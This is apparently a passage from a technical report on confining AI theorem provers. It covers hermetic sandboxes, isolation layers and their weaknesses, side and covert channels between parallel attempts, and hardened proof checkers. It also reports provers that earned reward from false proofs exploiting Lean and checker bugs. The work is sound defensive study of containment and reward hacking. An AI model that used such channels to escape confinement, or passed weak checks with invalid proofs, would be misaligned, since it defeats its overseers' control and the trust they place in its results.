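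A shell seems much easier to give up. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) compared three setups of Claude Opus 4.8 on 100 hard algebra problems. Claude Code, a general coding agent with a built-in shell, solved 63. When the researchers replaced its shell and file tools with specialised Lean tools and a new prompt, it solved 73. The same model in h1, their own simple loop, solved 83. The first gain can't be attributed entirely to the tools, because the prompt changed too. The second may partly reflect that h1 made the model continue after a failed submission.

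Other comparisons support this. Arnal and colleagues ran Claude Code with its shell, web access and subagents disabled. With Claude Opus 5, it solved 218 of the 341 tasks, compared with 211 for their own loop. Humanfia, a prover that checks its proofs through shell commands, solved 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, the same number as h1, but cost five times as much. Some of the extra cost is probably because Humanfia also starts a new session each round. In Lwin's tests with the coding agent OpenCode, Lean retrieval tools raised the number of software-verification tasks solved from 67 to 70 out of 100 and cut the cost from about $45 to $33.

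None of these experiments isolates the effect of Python or computer algebra, but both probably matter for some problems. One conjecture in Epoch AI's benchmark, posed by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun, fails at n = 550,172, a counterexample too large to find by hand. Lean can do such calculations, though less conveniently. The h1 agent had no tools for numerical work outside Lean, but it settled eight open problems, three of them about integer sequences.

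People can also do the numerical work and pass on the result. Tsoukalas and colleagues wanted to know whether two classes of functions coincide, a question from Ben Green's list of open problems. Their agent settled a version with real numbers but got stuck on the intended version with complex numbers. A floating-point calculation then suggested a counterexample. The researchers wrote the claim in Lean, and the agent proved that the counterexample works. This way, the prover doesn't need a numerical tool, but a person has to be available to run one.

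### OEIS Open

Adamczewski's benchmark allows a broader comparison, with 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of sequences and their known or suspected properties. Tsoukalas and colleagues compiled the conjectures for AlphaProof Nexus. They started with 2,649 open conjectures, had Gemini choose 500 that looked interesting but were not famous, and used a Gemini-based agent to translate these into Lean. Eight were excluded for technical reasons. A prover can settle a conjecture by proving either the statement or its negation.

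With the basic set-up and a limit of $50 each, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 conjectures, or 30%. GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. The most elaborate version of AlphaProof Nexus had settled 44, or 9%. The average cost of each conjecture settled by the three general models was $6 to $10, and the developers of AlphaProof Nexus reported an average of about $10.

Differences in models and checking complicate this victory for simple tools. AlphaProof Nexus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, while GPT-5.5 came out in April and Claude Opus 4.8 in May. Two or three months is a long time in this field. Tsoukalas and colleagues also had people review their 44 results for faulty translations into Lean, while Adamczewski did no such review of the 147. A faulty translation is often easier to settle than the real conjecture, so the new scores may be somewhat inflated.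 Even so, these results make it hard to argue that a prover needs an elaborate organisation of subagents to settle conjectures like these.

Adamczewski then tested additional tools on a random subset of 100 conjectures, with the limit raised to $200. One variant's container held the source text of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Another variant could delegate to subagents, keep a persistent memory and maintain a to-do list. Neither set of tools made a difference to accuracy.

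The study could easily have missed a small benefit from the papers. When a model settles about 40 conjectures out of 100, the standard error is around 5 percentage points, so an improvement of two or three points would look like noise. The two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had the highest scores, 43% to 44%, but ran only with the basic set-up, and they might have made better use of the papers.

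The result also depends on the choice of conjectures. For 47% of them, the OEIS entry for the sequence lists no links or references, and a library can't help much with a question that few people have written about. The basic agent already had a shell, Python and computer algebra, so the test doesn't measure what papers and subagents would add for an agent with fewer tools. Adamczewski also didn't test live search, which could find work published after 2022.

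### Whether provers can use what they read

Another explanation for the library's disappointing results is that models already know much of what is in it. Arnal and colleagues gave two models the relevant textbook passages, including an informal proof of the theorem they had to formalise. The models consulted the book in more than 93% of runs. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 of the 341 tasks with the book and 200 without it, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 with it and 133 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. In some runs, the way the book divided up its proof helped, while in others, models without the book found arguments that suited Lean better.

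Models may also struggle to apply what they find. *Re²Math* (2026) tests whether a model partway through a research proof can find a theorem in the literature and show that it applies. The best model succeeded 7.0% of the time, although several could find many more statements in genuine sources. If applying theorems is the main obstacle, access to more papers won't help until models get better at checking a theorem's assumptions.

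Searching the literature does sometimes turn up a result that a proof needs. An early version of *Matlas* (2026), a search engine for mathematical results, found a key technical result for an agent that then resolved an open conjecture. That agent reasoned in ordinary language, not in Lean. This is only one case, but a benchmark of obscure sequence conjectures would be unlikely to contain one like it.

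Provers that write Lean usually benefit most from looking up names in Mathlib. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) found that their agent's errors came mostly from choosing the wrong library theorem or tactic, or misusing the right one. Adding Mathlib search and live web search together helped modestly, but less than feedback from Lean or a memory of earlier attempts. The two searches weren't tested separately, so web search could account for anywhere from none to most of the gain.

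Their agent could make only one round of searches before writing each complete proof, which Moalla and colleagues think hid the value of searching. Moalla and colleagues' own agent, h1, can search, try something and search again. It solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems with all its tools, and 49 without its search tools, its scratch session for trying fragments and the server that reports goals and definitions. Restoring any one of the search tools, or the scratch session, recovered most of the loss. All these tools can run on a fixed copy of Mathlib inside the container, so the results support letting a Lean prover look things up, but not really connecting it to the web.

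### When subagents earn their place

Tsoukalas and colleagues tested what their subagents had contributed. The elaborate version of AlphaProof Nexus had solved 9 of 353 open problems from the Erdős collection. When they later tried the basic agent on those nine, it solved them all. The elaborate version was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems but cost about twice as much on most of the others. AlphaProof on its own, searching tactic by tactic, solved none. That last result compares a small specialised network with a large general model, so it is weak evidence of how much a tactic-by-tactic interface would hinder a stronger prover.

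The nine problems also favoured the elaborate version, because they were the ones it had already solved. Moalla and colleagues later ran h1 with the same Gemini model on six of them. On five, a single long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $121 per success, compared with 76% and $317 for the elaborate AlphaProof Nexus. On the sixth, Lean timed out in all sixteen of h1's attempts, and using subagents remained the better approach.

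Subagents look more valuable for work that is too large for one model to keep track of. Moalla and colleagues' agent works on a single file, and they expect that formalising whole textbooks, or something like Fermat's Last Theorem, will need parallel agents that share intermediate results. One of their examples is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, in which about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. A prover of that size can't work through a single user's compile button. Its tools could still be narrow, as long as the channels between its agents stay inside the environment and a meter counts the compute that all of them use.

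## Running the prover in a sealed environment

Restricting a prover's tools doesn't determine what those tools can access, because a Lean file is a program and an agent with a shell can start any program it finds. Isolation controls the machine the tools run on. Its strictest form is hermetic execution, in which a program's result depends only on declared inputs and the program has no access to the network or to undeclared files.

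### Hermetic builds

Engineers developed hermetic execution to make software builds repeatable. A build turns source code into a working program, and it often depends on things nobody wrote down, such as the compiler on one person's laptop. According to the documentation for Bazel, a widely used build tool, a hermetic build always gives the same output from the same source code and configuration, whatever else is on the machine. Bazel manages its own copies of compilers and libraries instead of using the machine's. It also identifies each input by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, so changing the input changes the hash.

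The build tool Nix enforces hermeticity by design, while Bazel relies more on its users to maintain it, according to Tweag's *How to keep a Bazel project hermetic?* (2022). The Nix manual's chapter *Building* explains that a program run by Nix can read its declared inputs and their dependencies, but very little else on the disk. The program starts in a fresh temporary directory. Nix clears its environment variables and sets its home directory to `/homeless-shelter` so that it doesn't pick up a user's personal settings. Its only network connection is a loopback, which leads back to the same environment.

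Nix collects a program's output only after the program has exited or Nix has killed it. The manual describes what remains as "just inert data". The same order makes sense for a prover, because a stopped program can't interfere with the files during collection.

A hermetic build can still leak information. Nix lets a build step that downloads a file use the network because the step's author declares the expected hash in advance, and a wrong file will fail the check. The check doesn't stop the same step from sending a message out, and its result would be just as repeatable if it did. Confining a prover means controlling traffic in both directions, so all downloading should finish before the prover starts.

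### A sealed Lean run, step by step

Lean suits this treatment well, because checking a proof takes a fixed set of files and nothing from the internet. A sealed run could go as follows:

1. Choose exact versions of Lean and Mathlib and record them in the project's configuration files.
2. Download both while the network is still on. Mathlib comes ready-compiled, at about 2 GB in the setup instructions for Reservoir's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, a Lean project on the language's package index.
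3. Start a new environment with no network.
4. Attach Lean and Mathlib as read-only files, and provide one writable directory for the proof and any scratch work.
5. Run everything as a user without administrative rights, under limits on memory, time and the number of processes.
6. Stop every process, then copy out the proof file.
7. Destroy the environment, and build the next one from the original files.

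Read-only inputs protect against accidental damage as well as deliberate tampering. Bazel's documentation lists writing to the source files during a build as a common mistake, because the first build can leave the files in a state that breaks the second. A prover that edits a lemma in a shared copy of Mathlib, even to fix it, could break later runs in the same way.

Pinning, or fixing exact software versions, takes some care. The Reservoir instructions for LeanEval, a benchmark from the organisation that develops Lean, pin the sandbox program, the proof exporter and the checker to exact revisions of their code. According to the instructions, the sandbox's tagged releases up to v0.1.15 lack fixes the checker needs, and its reported version number is unreliable. A hash or an exact revision ensures that operators get the same file every time, but it may still have bugs. An operator who downloads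 a compiled Mathlib is also trusting whoever compiled it.

Even with all seven steps in place, two attempts at a theorem may end differently. A time limit makes the result depend on how busy the machine is, and language models usually generate text partly at random. So the Lean build can be strictly hermetic, but an agent's whole run can't be unless the operators also record the model's replies and count them as inputs.

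### What each layer blocks and what it trusts

On Linux, a program must use system calls, which are requests to the operating system, to access files, networks and other programs. The Linux kernel (unrelated to Lean's kernel) allows or blocks each call. Most forms of isolation either hide these resources from a program or block some of its calls.

| Layer | What it blocks | What it trusts |
|---|---|---|
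| Unprivileged user | Changes to system files and settings | The Linux kernel's permission checks |
| Namespaces | Sight of the host's processes, files and network | The Linux kernel |
| Control groups | Use of memory and processor time beyond a cap | The Linux kernel's accounting |
| System-call filter | Kinds of request the program shouldn't need | The Linux kernel and whoever wrote the filter |
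| Landlock | Files and network ports outside a set of rules | The Linux kernel, in a recent enough version |
| Container | A combination of the above | The Linux kernel and the container software |
| Lightweight virtual machine | Direct calls to the host's Linux kernel | The processor, the virtual machine software and parts of the host's kernel |

A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a system resource. According to *What is sandboxing, and what does it entail?*, a discussion on the Nix forum, a Nix build on Linux gets private namespaces for process numbers, file systems, the network, communication between processes and the machine's name. A program whose network namespace contains only a loopback connection has no network connection to other machines. But Salaün (2026) cautions in *Landlock*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, that namespaces were not designed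 for access control, and that their complexity can create security problems when untrusted programs can manipulate them.

A system-call filter checks the number of each call and its arguments. Programs pass a file's name as a pointer to memory, which the filter can't follow. It can therefore block a program from opening any files, but not from opening one particular file. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that such filtering "isn't a sandbox". It reduces how much of the kernel a program can reach. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224. An agent with a shell, Python and computer algebra probably needs closer to 224. A process that only compiles Lean files could run under a much tighter filter, which is another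 reason to give a prover fewer tools.

Landlock can restrict access to particular files, which filters cannot do. A program uses it to give up access to directories or network ports, for itself and every program it later starts, and none of them can undo this. Version four added restrictions on connections over TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic. Version ten added restrictions on UDP, which carries many of the lookups that turn web addresses into numbers. Salaün recommends that programs drop any rule the running system doesn't support and carry on. That is sensible for an ordinary application, since some protection is better than none. For a prover it seems wrong, because the operators could believe they had blocked a channel that was open. A prover's run should not start if the system doesn't support one of its rules.

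Containers have one large weakness, because every program in them calls the host's Linux kernel directly. A lightweight virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel, and the processor's hardware helps isolate it from the host. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, a provisional guide for the university's software engineers, notes that real container escapes have used flaws in the Linux kernel, and rates a microVM as a materially stronger boundary.

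The trusted base of a microVM is still not small. Agache and colleagues built Firecracker, which runs microVMs for Amazon's cloud services, in about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in the program it replaced. But Firecracker also relies on 120,000 lines of virtualisation code in Linux, and on the host's scheduler and memory manager.

This extra protection barely reduces the number of theorems a prover can prove. A Firecracker microVM starts in under an eighth of a second and adds less than 5 MB of memory, which is trivial for an attempt that may last 72 hours. Firecracker doesn't support graphics processors, which would be a problem if the prover's neural network had to run inside the sandbox, but Lean doesn't need a graphics processor.

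### The April 2026 bug in Lean's runtime

All these layers sit outside Lean, and a bug that came to light in April 2026 helps to explain why they should. Ten AI agents had used Lean to write lean-zip, a file-compression program, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte always returns the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes setting a Claude agent to attack that program, after removing the proofs so that the agent wouldn't know anyone had verified the code. The agent ran 16 fuzzers (programs that feed software large amounts of malformed input) for about 19 hours, with more than 105 million executions in total.

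The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a way to crash the part that reads archives, which nobody had verified. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory and handles input and output for Lean programs. When a request was impossibly large, the runtime miscalculated how much memory to reserve, so incoming data could overflow the reserved space. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. The release notes for Lean 4.29.1, dated 14 April 2026, record a fix and new checks that should turn similar overflows into crashes.

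The proofs about lean-zip were correct, but they assumed that the Lean runtime was correct too. Everything that runs in Lean depends on the runtime, including a prover's tactics during elaboration, so it is part of the trusted base. The blog post demonstrates a memory error, not a sandbox escape or a proof of a false theorem. Still, attackers often use such errors to make a program do things its language doesn't allow, so restrictions written in Lean could fail even if they were all correct. If the operating system enforces the limits, a corrupted Lean process still has no network access and can write to only one directory.

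An operator who pinned Lean's version in March 2026 and never changed it would have repeatable runs that still contained the bug, so someone has to keep updating the pinned version.

### Epoch AI's container

Epoch AI's two 2026 benchmarks isolate their provers in much the same way. Each attempt runs in an ordinary Docker container with no network access. Besides the shell, Lean and the offline papers, Adamczewski and Bloom supply SageMath for computer algebra, Python libraries for symbolic and high-precision arithmetic, and Pantograph, which lets other programs operate Lean.

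The container mainly isolates the agent from the outside and places few restrictions on what it does inside, because the checker runs elsewhere with a clean copy of Lean. Operators therefore have to predict which files a mathematician might need, but not which programs they might want to run. During an attempt, the agent cannot install a missing package or look up a recent paper, such as one from 2024.

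Adamczewski and Bloom write that their verdicts still depend on Lean's kernel, the checker and the checker's sandbox. Adamczewski's list for the earlier benchmark is similar, but has container isolation as a whole in place of the sandbox. Inertness would also depend on the agent's container, Docker, the host's Linux kernel and the program that passes messages between the container and the model. Adamczewski and Bloom add Landlock around the checker's compilation step, where a malicious file could change a score, but they rely on Docker for the agent. Someone adapting the design for safety would probably start by putting the agent in a microVM.

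### The model is usually somewhere else

In most systems, the sealed container holds the model's tools but not the model itself. A language model consists of weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, and these usually run on the servers of the company that made it.

Epoch AI's agents use Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI, Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request. In each turn, Inspect sends the conversation so far to the model's server, and the model returns text that may include a request such as compiling a file. Inspect then runs the command in the container and adds the result to the conversation, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* likewise separates the harness, which runs this loop and keeps its records, from the compute, where commands run and files are stored.

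The harness handles communication with the model, so the container needs no network connection, even if the model runs on a remote server. The container also needs no password for the model's server and holds no model weights that a runaway program could copy. If the whole agent program runs inside the sandbox instead, as coding assistants often do, the sandbox needs a network route to the model. Lwin's local proxy provides one, and Docker Sandboxes keep the login token on the host so that a compromised sandbox can't steal it.

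Keeping the model outside has its own risks, though. A sealed container does not secure the server where the weights run. The harness is also outside the container and reads text chosen by the prover throughout the attempt, so a bug in it could be serious. The seal covers only tools that do their work inside the container. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, Inspect handles tool calls in its own main process and sends the risky part, such as a shell command, to the sandbox. If an engineer adds a web search that runs in the main process, the prover can search the web even though the container has no network and all its settings look correct.

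The same goes for AlphaProof, where sealing the machines that run Lean wouldn't by itself seal the machine that runs the neural network.

### Channels that remain

The connection to the model is the widest channel left in most sealed runs. On every turn, text that the prover influenced goes to the model company's servers, which may store it. Under the first test of inertness, the operators must either count this traffic as permitted output or run the model on their own machines, which requires having its weights. The models in Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and nobody outside the two companies can download them.

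Operators may also leave services reachable on purpose, such as a site for downloading packages. The University of Cambridge suggests starting with a list of common development services, blocking everything else, and adding further addresses for each project in a file that colleagues review. This is good practice for office programming, but the university also warns that an agent can misuse a service it is allowed to contact. The service runs outside the sandbox and acts on text from inside it, so the sandbox's security also depends on the service's bugs and permissions. Operators know most of what a proof search needs before it begins, so they can avoid this problem by copying in the packages beforehand, which is tedious but much safer.

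Shared hardware is harder to deal with, because two programs in separate sandboxes on one computer still compete for the same processor and memory. A side channel lets one program infer something about the other from the effects of that competition, such as small delays in its own work. In a covert channel, the two programs cooperate, and one creates delays that the other reads as a signal. Agache and colleagues write that Amazon needed its isolation to protect against both, and that the information Linux publishes about running processes has made this difficult for containers.

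A covert channel needs a receiver, so a lone prover on a dedicated machine has nothing to signal to. The risk is more realistic when operators run many attempts side by side, since copies of one model might interpret a signal in the same way. Giving each attempt its own machine would remove most of the problem but cost more. Cloud computing is cheap in large part because jobs share servers, and a large server can hold thousands of small jobs.

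Even in a sealed environment, the time at which a prover submits its answer gives an observer a little information. A 72-hour attempt lasts 259,200 seconds, so a submission time recorded to the second could carry almost 18 bits, about as much as a five-digit number and far less than the proof itself. If this matters, the operators can hold every result until a fixed hour.

### A circuit that became a radio

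An optimiser does not have to be a cunning adversary to use one of these channels. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes one that found a channel without any information about it. Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors. A computer program generated random designs, set them up on a physical board of switches, scored their output and bred new designs from the best ones. The score rewarded signals close to 25 kHz. It also rewarded strong signals, even if they were noise, because otherwise the process never got started.

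Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio signals from nearby computers, then amplified them. The signals held steady for the two thousandths of a second during which the program took its samples. In earlier experiments, circuits had come to depend on the oscilloscope Layzell was using to measure them, and stopped working when he unplugged it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite filters on the power supply.

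Selection kept the circuits that scored well, just as it had kept the tic-tac-toe player that made its opponents run out of memory, and the circuits had no concept of a radio, a laboratory or an outside world.

The parallel with a prover is loose. The radio channel let signals in but carried nothing out. The program also scored the circuits on a physical signal, which noise could directly improve, whereas a stray radio wave can't make an invalid proof valid. But training could still reward a prover with a deadline for habits that speed up its machine, much as selection rewarded circuits that picked up radio signals.

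Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced their evolved radio, because programmers must decide in advance which outside influences a simulated circuit can respond to. A prover restricted to a finite set of formal steps is limited in roughly the same way, apart from side effects of the software that carries out the steps. By contrast, engineers sandbox a general-purpose agent by starting with a real computer and removing the channels they know about.

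Changing things that shouldn't matter can reveal hidden dependencies. When Layzell replaced the transistors in a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30%, so the design depended on something that wasn't in the specification. Bazel's documentation recommends a similar check for builds, running each step twice or on different machines and comparing the hashes. A mismatch reveals an undeclared input or some randomness. A match is weaker evidence, and a channel that only carries information out would pass the test every time.

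## Checking the proof outside the prover's reach

A sealed container limits what a prover can do to the outside world, but an agent with a shell inside the container can still change Lean, Mathlib or the file that states the theorem. A success message from that container is therefore weak evidence that the theorem has been proved. The final check has to use a checker and a copy of the statement that the prover could never have altered.

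### Why Lean's own success message is not enough

When someone finishes a proof in an editor, Lean puts two blue ticks beside the theorem. According to Lean's manual, these are enough for everyday work, because they mean the kernel has accepted a proof. But that proof is of the statement as Lean interpreted it in that file, with whatever notation, definitions and axioms the file and its imports contain. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean also lets users mark an unfinished proof with `sorry`, and treats the missing part as an axiom. A theorem can therefore have blue ticks and still rely on a lemma that nobody has proved.

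Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes gaps of this kind. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms: one makes equivalent propositions equal, one makes related objects equal in a quotient, and one is a form of the axiom of choice. A stronger check, lean4checker, rereads the compiled file and runs its proofs through the kernel again, in case a program added a theorem without the kernel checking it.

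Both checks usually happen on a machine that has already run the author's code. According to the manual, once a determined attacker has compromised that machine, no further check on it is meaningful. The manual therefore distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or compromise the system. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. That seems the right default even for a prover with no bad intentions, because training can reward a misleading file as well as a real proof.

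### How Comparator reaches a verdict

Lean's developers recommend the checker Comparator for proofs that may be malicious. When Rute (2025) asked about it in *FRO's new verifier*, before its release, its author Henrik Böving said the design was to trust the file that states the problem and assume the submitted solution is "arbitrarily evil".

The trusted file, called the challenge, contains the theorem with `sorry` where the proof should go. For the theorem `swap`, it would contain the statement about "P and Q" and nothing more. The solution states the same theorem with a proof attached. Lean's documentation for Comparator describes what happens next:

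1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox that restricts where it can write.
2. In another sandbox, lean4export turns the compiled challenge into plain text.
3. Comparator builds and exports the solution in the same way. The prover's tactics run during this build.
4. Outside the sandbox, Comparator compares the two statements, along with every definition they depend on.
5. It rejects the solution if the proof uses an axiom that the operator hasn't permitted.
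6. It replays the whole solution through Lean's kernel, ignoring any verdict from the earlier build.

The comparison in step 4 is literal, so a solution that states an equivalent theorem in different terms fails even if the proof is correct. This is a minor drawback, since the prover can usually copy the statement.

Exporting to text matters because Lean's compiled files contain pointers, which are memory addresses. A checker that loads such a file follows pointers that an attacker may have chosen. In Comparator, a malicious compiled file can at worst take over the exporter, which runs in its own process and can only send text to the checker. Böving said in October 2025 that the central checking logic, without these protective layers, was 176 lines of code.

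Adamczewski and Bloom, who run Comparator in a separate container from the agent, list six kinds of cheating that this arrangement defeats:

| Attempt to cheat | What defeats it |
|---|---|
| Altering Lean, Mathlib or the statement in the agent's container | Only the text of the solution leaves that container |
| Changing the verdict with code that runs during elaboration | Comparator computes the verdict outside the build sandbox |
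| Proving a theorem that only resembles the target | Comparison with the trusted statement |
| Redefining a term so that the target becomes trivial | Comparison of the definitions behind the statement |
| Assuming the result | The axiom check |
| Getting a theorem past the kernel unchecked | The replay |

### What Comparator assumes

Comparator's guarantee depends on six stated assumptions:

- The challenge, everything it imports and the build configuration are trustworthy.
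- Nobody has already compiled the solution, or any other hostile file, in the checking environment.
- The sandbox program and the exporter are installed.
- The sandbox works, and the solution doesn't exploit a bug to escape from it.
- Lean's kernel is correct. If the operator also turns on nanoda, a separate kernel written in the programming language Rust, only one of the two has to be correct.
- The operator is not running Comparator from a privileged account.

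The second assumption is the easiest to break by accident. Opening a submission in an editor, even just to read it, runs its code, which may then change the challenge.

The sandbox blocks the network but lets the build read the entire file system, so an operator shouldn't keep passwords or other people's unpublished proofs on the checking machine. The recommended command adds a restriction to cover a weakness in the sandbox program on versions of Linux before 7.1. Honest proofs get the same verdicts without this restriction, so an operator who leaves it out has no obvious sign that the protection is missing.

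These checks add negligible time to a proof attempt that can last up to 72 hours. Böving reported that checking one proof took 20 seconds on a single processor core, including rechecking the parts of Mathlib it imported.

### SafeVerify and a second count

SafeVerify is an older checker for the same job. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, it compares two compiled files, one containing the target theorem and the other the submission. It replays both through the kernel, checks that both contain the same theorem, requires matching definitions and allows only the three standard axioms. By default it replays the contents of the two files but not the libraries they import. Some sites that offer bounties for proofs use it, and Tsoukalas and colleagues used it for AlphaProof Nexus.

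SafeVerify differs from Comparator mainly in that it loads compiled files directly. In January 2026, Hanson posted a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that SafeVerify accepted (*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, 2026). Comparator rejected it because the trick stopped working once the proof was converted to text. SafeVerify's maintainer released a fix within six hours, but Böving argued that similar attacks would keep appearing for any checker that loads compiled files.

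Adamczewski used SafeVerify for the OEIS benchmark and split each attempt across three containers. The agent worked in the first, the second compiled its source text, and the third ran SafeVerify on the compiled result. This separates the build from the check more strongly than Adamczewski and Bloom's later arrangement, which runs both in one container with Landlock between them. But the compiled file still passes from the second container to the third, and Hanson's attack used compiled files. Comparator passes only text from the build to the checks, which seems the better choice. An operator who wanted both protections could run Comparator's build and checks in separate containers.

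As a cross-check, Adamczewski ran Comparator on all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions. Of the 147 solutions that SafeVerify had accepted, Comparator rejected five, all on conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because the check ran out of time or memory. This brought the total to 147 − 5 + 2 = 144 and lowered the score from 30% to 29%.

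Neither cause suggests that Claude cheated, and a difference of three hardly changes the benchmark's conclusions. But the two recovered proofs show that a checker with tight limits of its own can reject valid proofs.

### Provers that learned to pass weak checks

A prover trained by reinforcement learning gets a reward when a checker accepts its proof. If the checker accepts some invalid proofs, training can reward the prover for producing them.

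DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in 2025 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, was credited with at least three proofs that depended on a bug in Lean, according to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026). One was for miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, and two were for PutnamBench, which draws on the Putnam competition. The bug let Lean report success even though the theorem had not passed the kernel in the ordinary way, and it suppressed the usual warning about a gap in the proof. Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.20.0.

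A later audit found many more proofs like these three. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran the 7-billion-parameter version of the model on 659 PutnamBench problems, using an older version of Lean that still had the bug. They had Lean list the axioms used by every proof that compiled, and threw out the proofs that relied on the axiom behind `sorry`.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
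|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Between 31% and 44% of the apparent successes were false. In whole-proof generation, quadrupling the number of attempts seemed to solve five more problems, but the audited total rose by only one, so most of the apparent gain came from proofs that exploited the bug. The counts come from single runs, and Vamshi and Yang decline to conclude that tree search itself caused its larger number of false proofs.

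The audit doesn't support Ammanamanchi and colleagues' conclusion that provers trained in this way will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Vamshi and Yang tested two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, with the same version of Lean and found no such proofs from either. DeepSeek's model also produced no successful ones on two physics benchmarks, perhaps because it lacked the knowledge of formal physics needed to set up the conditions the bug required. A better guess is that provers sometimes learn to exploit a loophole during training, and that nobody can predict which ones will.

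Comparator's design suggests that it would have caught these proofs, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it doesn't address this bug. It looks for the theorem in the exported solution, checks the axioms and replays the proof, and all the false proofs in the later audit depended on an axiom that it forbids by default. Listing the axioms was enough here, but it is generally a weaker safeguard, because the same copy of Lean that ran the prover's code also prints the list. Rute knew of a bug that made the list come out empty for a proof that did use axioms.

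Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the strictest available checks during training as well as in the final evaluation, but strict checks are slow. In the discussion that Rute started, Jannis Limperg explained that expensive graphics processors sit idle while a checker works through each batch of proofs. Böving guessed that a check would have to take about a second or less, not 20. Rute and Limperg wanted a faster version that took Mathlib's theorems as given, but Böving didn't want an official tool whose approval could mean several different things. Rute worried that without a good fast checker, developers would unknowingly train models to exploit weaknesses in Lean.

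Rute pointed out that Comparator only has to examine proofs that already compile, so the check may add less time than it seems. If one attempt in 20 compiles, a 20-second check adds an average of one second per attempt. As provers improve, more of their attempts will compile and the time saved will shrink. Developers could then run the strict check on only a random sample, which wouldn't stop every false reward but would show whether a model had begun to receive them.

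### The kernel bugs of July 2026

Every check described so far relies on the kernel. A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a false statement, and because anything follows from a contradiction, one such bug is usually enough to "prove" any statement.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records the first of two flaws in July. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released the fix on 22 July. Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already get a false theorem accepted by cruder means. Comparator was not affected, because it replays the proof in a process where the prover's code has never run.

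The second bug was more serious. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from an account by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a complete disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1.

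Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, which was false. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day. De Moura describes the fault as a missing check in the software, not a flaw in Lean's logic. According to Lean's release notes, Comparator was affected this time, because the false proof survived the export to text and the final replay used the same faulty kernel.

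The disproof had also passed nanoda, the independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Its bug was different from the one in Lean's kernel, and the proof exploited both. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it, about a week before Gopinathan's report, so only people with an out-of-date copy were exposed.

Isabelle developer Lawrence Paulson opens his Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?* by announcing the refutation as sensational news, then reveals that it is wrong. Researchers have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and Paulson acknowledges that another could appear tomorrow.

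The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists a dozen kernel fixes and improvements, including the two from July, though some only made the kernel more robust. Besides the Collatz bug, the notes mark one soundness bug as affecting Comparator, unless the operator also used a separate checker such as nanoda.

A later bug lay outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the company's researchers, working with GPT-5.6, got blue ticks beside a false proof of the theorem. Lean can settle a calculation by running compiled code, and for one text-handling function the compiled code did not match Lean's logical definition. The kernel accepts the results of compiled code only through an extra axiom, so the false proof could be detected by checking its list of axioms. Comparator's default settings reject that axiom.

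### Why two kernels are worth less than they seem

The usual argument for a second kernel is that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in the other. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes this argument about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November 2026. The proof takes about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read, so mathematicians have to rely mainly on checkers. Lean's developers ran the proof through their checker and declared "full confidence" in it the day after the announcement.

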